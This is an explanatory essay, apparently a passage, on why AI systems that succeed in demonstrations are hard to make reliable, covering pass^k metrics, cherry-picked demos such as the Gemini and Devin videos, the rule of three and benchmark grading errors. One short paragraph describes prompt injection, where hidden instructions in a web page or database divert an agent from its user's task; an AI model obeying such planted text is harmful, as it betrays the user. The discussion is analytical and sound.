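# Why machine learning systems that demonstrate well are hard to make reliable

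## What reliability means and how it differs from capability

A machine learning system's capability is what it can do on at least some attempts. Its reliability is how consistently it does those things, how well it keeps doing them when conditions change, and how foreseeable and limited in harm its failures are. A program that books a flight correctly in a demonstration is capable of booking flights. An airline that wants to offer the program to customers also needs to know how it will perform over the next ten thousand bookings.

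*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies to AI a definition of reliability that engineers used long before language models existed. A reliable system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and its makers have evidence that it does. By this definition, an average score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) measures only capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines reliability more loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. The engineering definition is harder to satisfy because anyone who claims a system is reliable must state what counts as a failure and where the claim stops applying.

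### Learned models and why their output varies

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In training, the model produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns first from an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further on chosen examples, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. Nobody writes down the rules that result, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* even developers often cannot anticipate specific ways in which a model will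 fail.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Since each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, one different draw near the start can lead to a different answer.

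The same prompt often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total, and a server that handles many users' requests in one batch may add in a different order when the batch size changes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, are especially vulnerable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small rounding differences in early tokens grow into different chains of working and affect accuracy.

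An agent is a language model that completes a task by using software tools to take a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or issuing a refund. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. A result for one combination therefore may not hold after someone changes either part.

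### Success rates, pass@k, pass^k and nines

A run is one complete attempt at a task. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, either for one task or averaged over many. An average can hide large differences between tasks, since the same agent may succeed on 90% of runs of one task and 50% of runs of another.

Two further measures describe what happens over several runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced for a benchmark of simulated customer service, is the probability that all k runs succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

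- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

For a set of tasks, testers calculate each metric per task and then average the results. If each run has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with discovery, as in programming, where software can test many candidate solutions and keep one that works. Pass^k suits customer service, because every customer's run has to go right.

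Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass^k from c successes in n runs. The unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Suppose an agent succeeds on six of eight runs. There are 20 ways to choose three successes and 56 ways to choose any three runs, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate would give about 42%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

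High success rates are usually counted in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. At 10,000 runs a day, those three success rates mean 1,000, 100 and 10 daily failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan forecast in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research on agents, that each nine will be about as hard to gain as the one before, even though the later gains look trivial as percentages. They also judge that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines, or 99.9% to 99.999%, before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

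### Four dimensions from safety engineering

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from fields where failures can kill people. Aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing use very different technology, but they share four concerns when assessing a system.

Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. A reactor's protection system must respond identically whenever conditions call for a shutdown. If an agent approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two, it treats customers with equal claims unequally. The agent's sequence of actions and its cost can also vary, which makes auditing and budgeting harder even when the outcome is right.

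Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions depart from normal. Aviation regulators require sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration, and engineers want performance to decline gradually under such stress instead of collapsing. An AI agent faces similar conditions when a search tool times out, a database returns its fields in a new order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

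A system is predictable if people can tell when it is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of failure modes and estimate their probabilities, and many safety systems switch to a restricted safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold. An agent's confidence score can serve a similar purpose, but the score can go wrong in two ways.

The first fault in a system's stated confidence is poor calibration, which means the confidence doesn't match how often the system is right. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that automatically blocks code changes whenever a reviewing agent is more than 85% confident of a bug. If the agent's 90%-confidence warnings are right only 55% of the time, the rule blocks dozens of sound changes. The other fault is poor discrimination, which means the confidence doesn't separate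 the system's right answers from its wrong ones. To measure discrimination, testers pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. Confidence assigned at random would score about half.

Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which answers to check. A second system, also right 70% of the time, reports 95% on every right answer and 30% on every wrong one. Its percentages are somewhat off, but they separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both properties, and lower is better. It is 0.21 for the first system and about 0.03 for the second.

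Bounded severity, the fourth dimension, is about how bad failures are. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but tolerates much more frequent minor faults. Rabanser and colleagues call this dimension "safety" in a narrow sense, and compute risk as the probability that an agent breaks a constraint multiplied by the expected severity when it does. Two file-management agents might both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one fails by misnaming folders and the other by permanently deleting shared documents. The paper leaves severity out of its overall reliability average because averaging would give a misleadingly high score to an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

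Pan and colleagues use a different decomposition, which adds recoverability (whether people can detect, stop or reverse a failure) and governability (whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time). They are also stricter about success, counting a correct answer as a failure if it follows from invalid reasoning. They count abstention, where the system declines to act or passes the case to a person, as reliable behaviour when the system lacks support for a conclusion.

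None of these measures yet provides the kind of guarantee an aircraft manufacturer gives. Calculating the classical measure of reliability, the probability of operating without failure, requires an agreed definition of failure and a known distribution of demands, but an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their metrics as a substitute until the field can specify both.

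### Two agents with the same success rate

To measure outcome consistency, they take each task's success rate p over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every run of every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

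Suppose two agents repeatedly attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 and never solves the other 20. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8, independently on each run.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | about 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | more than 0.999 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A benchmark that reports only the average cannot distinguish agents A and B. Any agent that averages 80% must fall between them on the other three measures. Small samples also make the two agents look more alike. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.49 for consistency on average, well above its true 0.36, because short streaks of good or bad luck look like consistency.

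Agent B is the better choice for programming tasks where automatic tests can reject a bad solution and a failed run wastes only computing time. Five tries will almost always produce something that works, whereas extra tries with agent A don't help. Agent A is preferable for unattended customer service, but only if the operator knows which kinds of request it fails and sends them elsewhere, so that it handles only those it can do dependably. The operator can't do this with agent B, since any request may be the one that fails. Consistency is also unwanted in some work, such as story writing, where an assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time.

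One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds as accuracy approaches 100%, but reply that agents have not reached that level on realistic tasks. At an average success rate of 99%, the objection holds on one measure but not on another. Outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.96, so agents of types A and B differ little on that measure. Over 100 runs, however, a type A agent still has a pass^100 of 0.99, while a type B agent drops to 0.37. A high success rate also doesn't guarantee robustness, because a rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others.

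### How much reliability a use requires

How reliable a system must be depends first on what a failure costs. Suppose an agent saves $5 of labour on every run. If a failure costs $20 to fix, the agent saves money overall at any failure rate below 25%. If a failure costs $5,000, the failure rate has to stay below 0.1%, which means a success rate above 99.9%, or three nines. This calculation assumes that the operator can absorb the losses and average them out over many runs, which isn't true for an erased production database or a wrong drug dose.

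It also depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews and approves the agent's output, from automation, where that output is the final action. A programmer who reads a coding assistant's bad suggestion loses a little time and discards it, and the paper credits this review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. No one reviews what an unattended customer-service agent does before it takes effect. The same agent, succeeding on 90% of tasks and failing unpredictably on the rest, may be unacceptable as a replacement for a person but useful as an assistant, to the extent that its reviewer can notice errors.

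### Deliberate attacks

People can also deliberately make AI systems fail. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that an agent will read, and the instructions divert the agent from its user's task. Researchers disagree about whether reliability includes resistance to such attacks. Rabanser and colleagues limit the term to natural variation and incidental faults, while Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions among those that a reliability claim should specify.

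The wider definition is sensible for a company about to expose an agent to the public, but it requires different evidence. Testers can estimate the rate of ordinary failures from a sample of ordinary use. An attacker searches for an input that makes the agent fail and then uses it repeatedly, so a fault that occurs once in a million normal runs can occur in every run the attacker makes. Even a very high success rate on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attack.

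## What a demonstration shows

A demonstration is one or more runs that somebody has chosen to show. A genuine demonstration proves that the system can succeed at least once under the conditions shown. It is weak evidence of reliability, because the audience rarely learns how many other runs there were or how they ended.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a system succeeds on one run in ten, and its developers film 30 runs to get a good one. The chance that all 30 fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance of at least one success, called pass@30, is about 96%. With a success rate of 1%, they would need about 300 runs for a similar chance. A text generator can produce 300 outputs in about an hour, while filming 300 drives would take a car company weeks.

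Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a system succeeds 90% of the time or only 10%. If the developers commit beforehand to showing a single run, whatever happens, a success is nine times as likely from the 90% system as from the 10% system, so the viewer learns a lot from seeing one. If they instead show the best of 30 runs, the 90% system will almost certainly produce a success, and the 10% system will produce one 96% of the time. The viewer then learns almost nothing about which system it is, although the footage may look the same as footage of a single run chosen in advance.

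Editing makes the effect much stronger. Suppose a task has five steps and the system manages each one 10% of the time. An unbroken run succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If developers instead film each step separately, up to 30 times, and join the good takes, they have about an 81% chance of getting a complete video.

These figures assume that every run has the same, independent chance of success. A system like agent A above always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, so filming repeated attempts at a task wouldn't help its developers. They could still get a flawless demonstration by choosing one of the 80 tasks it solves.

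### Where selection enters

The simplest kind of selection is choosing which output to publish. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, it printed samples that its staff had picked by hand. In a footnote to the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged "some meta-cherry-picking" but said it thought the samples were fairly representative. It reported that a good sample took a few tries and that about half the outputs on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. That figure is rough, since the announcement doesn't define "reasonable", but it gave readers something to compare the samples with. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Three months later, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and sampling setting so that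 researchers could examine text nobody had picked.

Developers can also choose the wording of the request. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to respond in real time to speech and moving images. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a Google post from the same day, explained some of the prompting behind the video. Staff had used still images and typed text. When shown only a picture of a fist, the model described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when it was shown all three hand shapes together and given a hint that this was a game. For a trick with a ball under shuffled cups, the prompt supplied a notation for the ball's position and two worked examples before the model had to follow a new swap. Chen wrote that the model still didn't always get the trick right, and that it sometimes made mistakes when the swap involved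 two empty cups.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real, Fortune (2023) reported. Her defense is compatible with the criticism, since the responses answered easier questions than viewers thought. Google had also edited the timing. A caption at the start disclosed that it had shortened the sequences, while a note about reduced delays was in the description under the video, below the "more" button, as the law firm Kelley Drye observed. After an inquiry by an advertising watchdog, Google agreed to unlist the video and leave it viewable beside the explanatory post, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

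The choice of task matters just as much. The start-up Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. Wu (2024) described it in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* as able to carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". One launch video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* collects the objections that followed. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the post, which didn't include that request, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin found and fixed a bug, but in a file it had created itself. A critic did the job the client had asked for in about 30 minutes, while Devin took many hours to do its version.

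Critics also noticed the words "road damage" in the search box, a sign that Cognition had looked for a suitable job. 80 Level points out that companies commonly choose suitable tasks for promotional material. Changing the job is the more serious fault, because success at one task doesn't show that the agent could have done another.

The research company Answer.AI later spent a month testing Devin on 20 tasks of its own. Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. That is a success rate of 15%, though with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Cognition had published a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since the tasks were different, but the benchmark score was still a much better guide to what to expect than the video.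 Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so neither figure describes current ones.

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X on Californian roads, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, describes later testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software. He said the car used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters. Drivers had to take control during test runs, and a car that was meant to park itself hit a fence. According to Fortune (2023), neither Tesla nor its chief executive, Elon Musk, mentioned these problems in the video or in public comments. Success on one route that the team had prepared for is poor evidence of robustness, because customers also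 need the car to handle other roads.

With robots, the audience also needs to know who is in control. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas got up from the floor and walked around a stage for several minutes without a visible mistake. The company acknowledged that an engineer was steering it from nearby. Robotics start-ups usually prefer videos to live shows because they can edit out the failures, according to the Associated Press report in WTOP News' *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026). A few months before CES, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, a $20,000 household robot from 1X Technologies. It took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper*, 2025). A person wearing a virtual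 reality headset controlled it throughout, and Fortune (2025) reported that it did none of the tasks in Stern's test autonomously.

Those companies disclosed the human operator, but US prosecutors allege that Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, did not. Saniger told investors that AI completed customers' purchases and that people stepped in only for "edge cases". Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made purchases by hand, and that Nate later also used bots for some purchases. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the announcement of the charges by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts the app's automation rate at "effectively zero percent". If the allegations are right, customers who saw a purchase go through before Nate used bots were seeing work done by people.

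### What demonstrations are good for

Elluswamy defended the Tesla video by saying that its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". This is a weak reason to show the film to customers, but it describes a real use of demonstrations. A single success shows that something can be done, and researchers often need to know that when deciding what to work on next. GPT-2 answered questions and translated text without any training specific to those tasks. OpenAI conceded that the model scored far below specialised systems, but argued that more computing power and data should raise its scores. That made the result worth pursuing even though the model was no use as a translator.

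A remotely piloted robot can be informative in the same way. The Atlas show was good evidence that the robot's joints and motors could produce fluid movement, but it gave much less evidence about whether software could decide where to put the feet.

Selection is also harmless when the user can repeat it, as in programming tasks where automatic tests reject bad solutions. A machine-checked mathematical proof is the extreme case, since its correctness doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it.

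Much ordinary work is harder to check. Devin produced a visual theme for a website that looked right, but when a member of the Answer.AI team tried to change it, they found that it did nothing and the colours came from the default theme. Another team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a database feature, then gave up and wrote it themselves in about 90 minutes. In cases like these, failed attempts take the user longer than doing the work would, so the user needs to know how often they happen.

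### Why people expect too much after one success

In people, certain abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, so an employer who has seen the first doesn't test the second. A learned model acquires its abilities from examples and may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how a more capable model can do worse in use when people misjudge what it can do. One of its hypothetical models can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose that users correctly give the first model only arithmetic questions, but give the second all three kinds in equal numbers because it seems good at mathematics. The first model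 is then right every time, and the second only two-thirds of the time.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, and trained a small language model to predict when an answer to one question would change people's expectations about another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, their inference could be wrong. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that a model would solve a plain arithmetic problem, but Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, got the first right and the second wrong. It also tracked players'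 positions correctly in one football puzzle and failed on another with nearly the same wording.

The researchers scored eight models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' actual answers. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, with more weight on doubt when mistakes matter more. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, for a user who would hand over any question with a better than even chance of success, but worst, at 0.379, for a user who insisted on 99% confidence. The gap at 99% was small, with the best model at 0.392, and all eight models are now old. The expectations also came from the trained predictor, and participants had seen only one earlier answer. The result is therefore better evidence that a stronger model can mislead careful users than of how much current models do.

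In the survey, the predicted chance that people would revise their expectations was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. A developer who shows only successes therefore withholds the results most likely to change people's expectations.

People also start with high expectations of AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues gave 203 participants 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Those who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Feedback on actual scores corrected most of the error within four to six sets. But after all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 of a question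 above people whom the researchers had matched to those systems in performance. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less from subject to subject than a person's.

This last finding complicates the idea that people treat a model as they would a colleague, because they seem to expect it to be equally good at everything. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment on decisions, gives more direct evidence that people use humans as a template for predicting models. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On a scale where 0 means that the average prediction matched what people chose and 1 means that it matched what the model chose, the results for individual problems fell between 0.08 and 0.20. The choices had no right answers, so the experiment can't show how people judge success rates, but it does show that they predicted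 the model's choices by thinking about people.

First-time users of AI agents can expect too little of them as well as too much. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some users broke their task into small steps that the agent didn't need, and one was surprised to get researched, organised slides without having supplied any source material.

Experience with a system is of limited help when its failures follow no visible pattern. Devin completed the first two tasks that Answer.AI gave it, so the team widened its testing, but Devin completed only one of the other 18. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, the chance of both early tasks succeeding would have been less than 2%, so the early tasks were probably easier than the later ones. The team couldn't tell this in advance. It reported that tasks resembling the early successes failed in unexpected ways, and that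 it never found a rule for predicting which tasks would work.

### What a demonstration would have to disclose

To estimate a system's success rate from a demonstration, a viewer needs to know the number of attempts and the developers' rule for stopping. Knowing that the system worked on the fourth try helps a little, but if the developers stopped at the first success, dividing successes by attempts overestimates the rate on average. If the true rate is 10%, this estimate averages about 26%. Developers can avoid the bias by fixing the number of runs beforehand and reporting them all.

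Viewers also need to know how the developers chose the task and what they gave the system, including hints, worked examples and any preparation of the setting. In a live demonstration, the developers get one visible attempt and cannot edit it, but they still choose the task, and a person may be steering the system, as with Atlas. Developers should count and describe each human intervention, because a run that succeeded only because a person intervened is a failure if the product will have to work alone.

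People who publish a demonstration need to describe the failures as well as count them, since a failed run that wastes an hour is a very different problem from one that ends in a crash into a fence. They also need to put this information where viewers will see it, rather than in a note below a "more" button.

Answer.AI's report comes close to this standard. An appendix lists all 20 tasks with the request, the outcome and a comment on what went wrong. The weak point is the definition of success. The team counted research on building a chat bot as a success although the code was not fully correct, because it wanted only a general idea of how to proceed. Readers can see that judgment and disagree with it, which they can't do when a figure is published without its method. In November 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a video of humanoid robots copying their operators' punches and somersaults.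 It labelled the video as remote operation and claimed 99.8% synchronisation, but did not disclose how it calculated that figure, according to UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian*.

An adequate disclosure could fit in a caption. For example, a video of an office agent could carry this note: "We ran this request 20 times. The agent finished 13 runs alone and 3 after a person stepped in. It failed 4, and in one of those it deleted a file. We tried eight tasks and are showing the one that went best." A viewer could work out that the agent succeeded unaided in 65% of runs, or 80% if the runs with human help are counted. The viewer would also know to expect worse results on the other seven tasks and to back up files before using the agent.

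## How much testing rare failures require

If the office agent in that sample caption had succeeded on all 20 runs, a viewer could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 14%. Even an agent that fails one run in ten succeeds on all 20 runs 12% of the time.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each run independently with probability p, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough runs that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

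(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Failure rate p | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

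Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many runs as the one before. These run counts are minimums, because the tests allow no failures. Testing for 99.9% success takes about 4,740 runs if one failure is allowed and about 6,300 if two are.

A system has to be much more reliable than the standard to have a good chance of passing the test, so a developer who wants to demonstrate a 99.9% success rate needs a system that succeeds about 99.99% of the time. A system that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, compared with 74% for one that succeeds 99.99% of the time.

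### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years.

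That is the best case. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have about three fatal accidents over that distance, so it would almost certainly fail the test. If the cars are really 20% safer than people, developers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they are safer at all, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If the cars are 5% safer, developers would need 215 billion miles. Less serious events are much easier to measure. Developers could use 1.6 million miles of crash-free driving, which the fleet could finish in a month, to show that a car's rate of reported crashes is no higher than that of human drivers. They would then need another reason to believe that a low crash rate implies a low death rate.

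The times depend heavily on fleet size. With 10,000 cars, 275 million miles takes less than seven weeks and 11 billion takes about five years. A company that runs a large public service can eventually collect this evidence, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock's argument is strongest against the idea that developers can prove safety by test-driving before they launch.

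Aircraft software has to meet an even stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run it for an average of about 10 billion hours to see one failure. One computer would take 1.14 million years, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years.

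Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the chance that a system will keep working when an observer knows only that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance of it lasting at least another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. The observer can give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours only after it has run for a billion hours without failing.

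According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate such levels by statistical testing. But this is impossible only for extreme requirements. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantifying reliability is practical in some cases, and that developers who merely follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk. To show that a customer-service agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, an operator needs a few thousand test conversations. That number is manageable, so the main difficulty is making sure the conversations are valid evidence.

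### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their cases from real use. Suppose 1% of customers ask for something that the test leaves out, and the agent fails half of those requests. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.5%, five times the rate that 2,995 clean runs appeared to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini note that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers had no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

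The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task usually aren't. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a different agent completes 100 tasks 30 times each without a failure. If those 3,000 runs were independent, they would be enough to show 99.9% reliability. But if the agent either always or never completes a given task, repeating the task adds no information, and testers can conclude only that the agent fails on fewer than about 3% of tasks.

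Finally, the system must not change during the test. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a month would need three months without a failure to demonstrate 99.99% success. If the operator replaces the model or edits its instructions during that time, the count, strictly speaking, has to start again. The same is true after a repair, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. The only way Littlewood and Strigini could see to rule this out was to run the repaired software for a long time. The risk is a greater worry when a neural network is retrained, because the weights that produce one wrong answer also help produce many right ones.

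### Grading errors

Testers also need to know which runs failed. If 1% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect system scores 99%, and testers can't tell from the raw score alone whether it really fails 1% of the time.

Many benchmarks have error rates well above that. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one more. One of the faulty problems describes ten cow stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls".

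Developers had largely stopped using GSM8K because models scored about 95% and people attributed the remaining errors to bad questions. But the models averaged 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 after the cleaning, so roughly half of their apparent failures were real. On SVAMP, another mathematics benchmark, bad questions accounted for 77% of the errors. The cleaned tests also exposed failures on very easy questions. When told that someone had stirred coffee with a pen and that "it got full of ink", most of the models answered that "it" meant the pen. These models were from January 2025 or earlier, so the counts don't apply to current ones, but a noisy answer key would make rare failures even harder to detect in a better model.

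Tests of agents have the same problem, often to a greater degree. A 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 simulated airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the agents' accuracy rose substantially and their calibration improved, since a wrong key no longer made confident, correct agents look overconfident. Consistency and robustness showed no dependable improvement, so grading errors don't explain all of the unreliability the researchers measured.

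OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming problems. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct programs for not matching one particular implementation. OpenAI had picked problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs, so the sample probably contained a higher proportion of faulty problems than the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken.

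These checks are better at finding sound work that a benchmark marks wrong than bad work that it marks right. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares human and automated reviews of τ-bench's airline tasks. The automated reviewer examines only failed runs, using the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Vendrow and colleagues' method has a similar gap, since it would miss a wrong answer that every model also gave. Marking bad work right is the more dangerous error for anyone trying to demonstrate several nines, because it counts real failures as successes.

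METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons, the lengths of task that an agent is predicted to complete 50% and 80% of the time. It doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, partly because a few broken tasks or a small change of method would shift it much more than the other two. METR would also need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. It expects the 99% figure to follow a similar trend to the other two. Even if it does, users would learn how fast that time horizon is growing but not how long it is.

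### Does every nine take the same amount of work?

Andrej Karpathy led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the years between a demonstration and a product as a "march of nines". He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect much the same of agents.

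Karpathy's evidence was his own experience. He thought his team had gone through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, but said he didn't know the exact number. That estimate is too rough to show whether one nine took longer than another.

A simple hypothetical model shows what would have to be true for the claim to hold. In this model, a system succeeds 90% of the time and its failures come in many types. Engineers fix the most common type first, and every fix works without breaking anything else.

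In the geometric version, each type is half as common as the one before. In the power-law version, which has exponent 2, a type's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its rank, so the tenth most common type is 100 times rarer than the most common. The power-law version has a much longer tail of rare types than the geometric one.

| Success rate to reach | Geometric: total fixes | Geometric: rarest type to fix | Power law: total fixes | Power law: rarest type to fix |
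|---|---|---|---|---|
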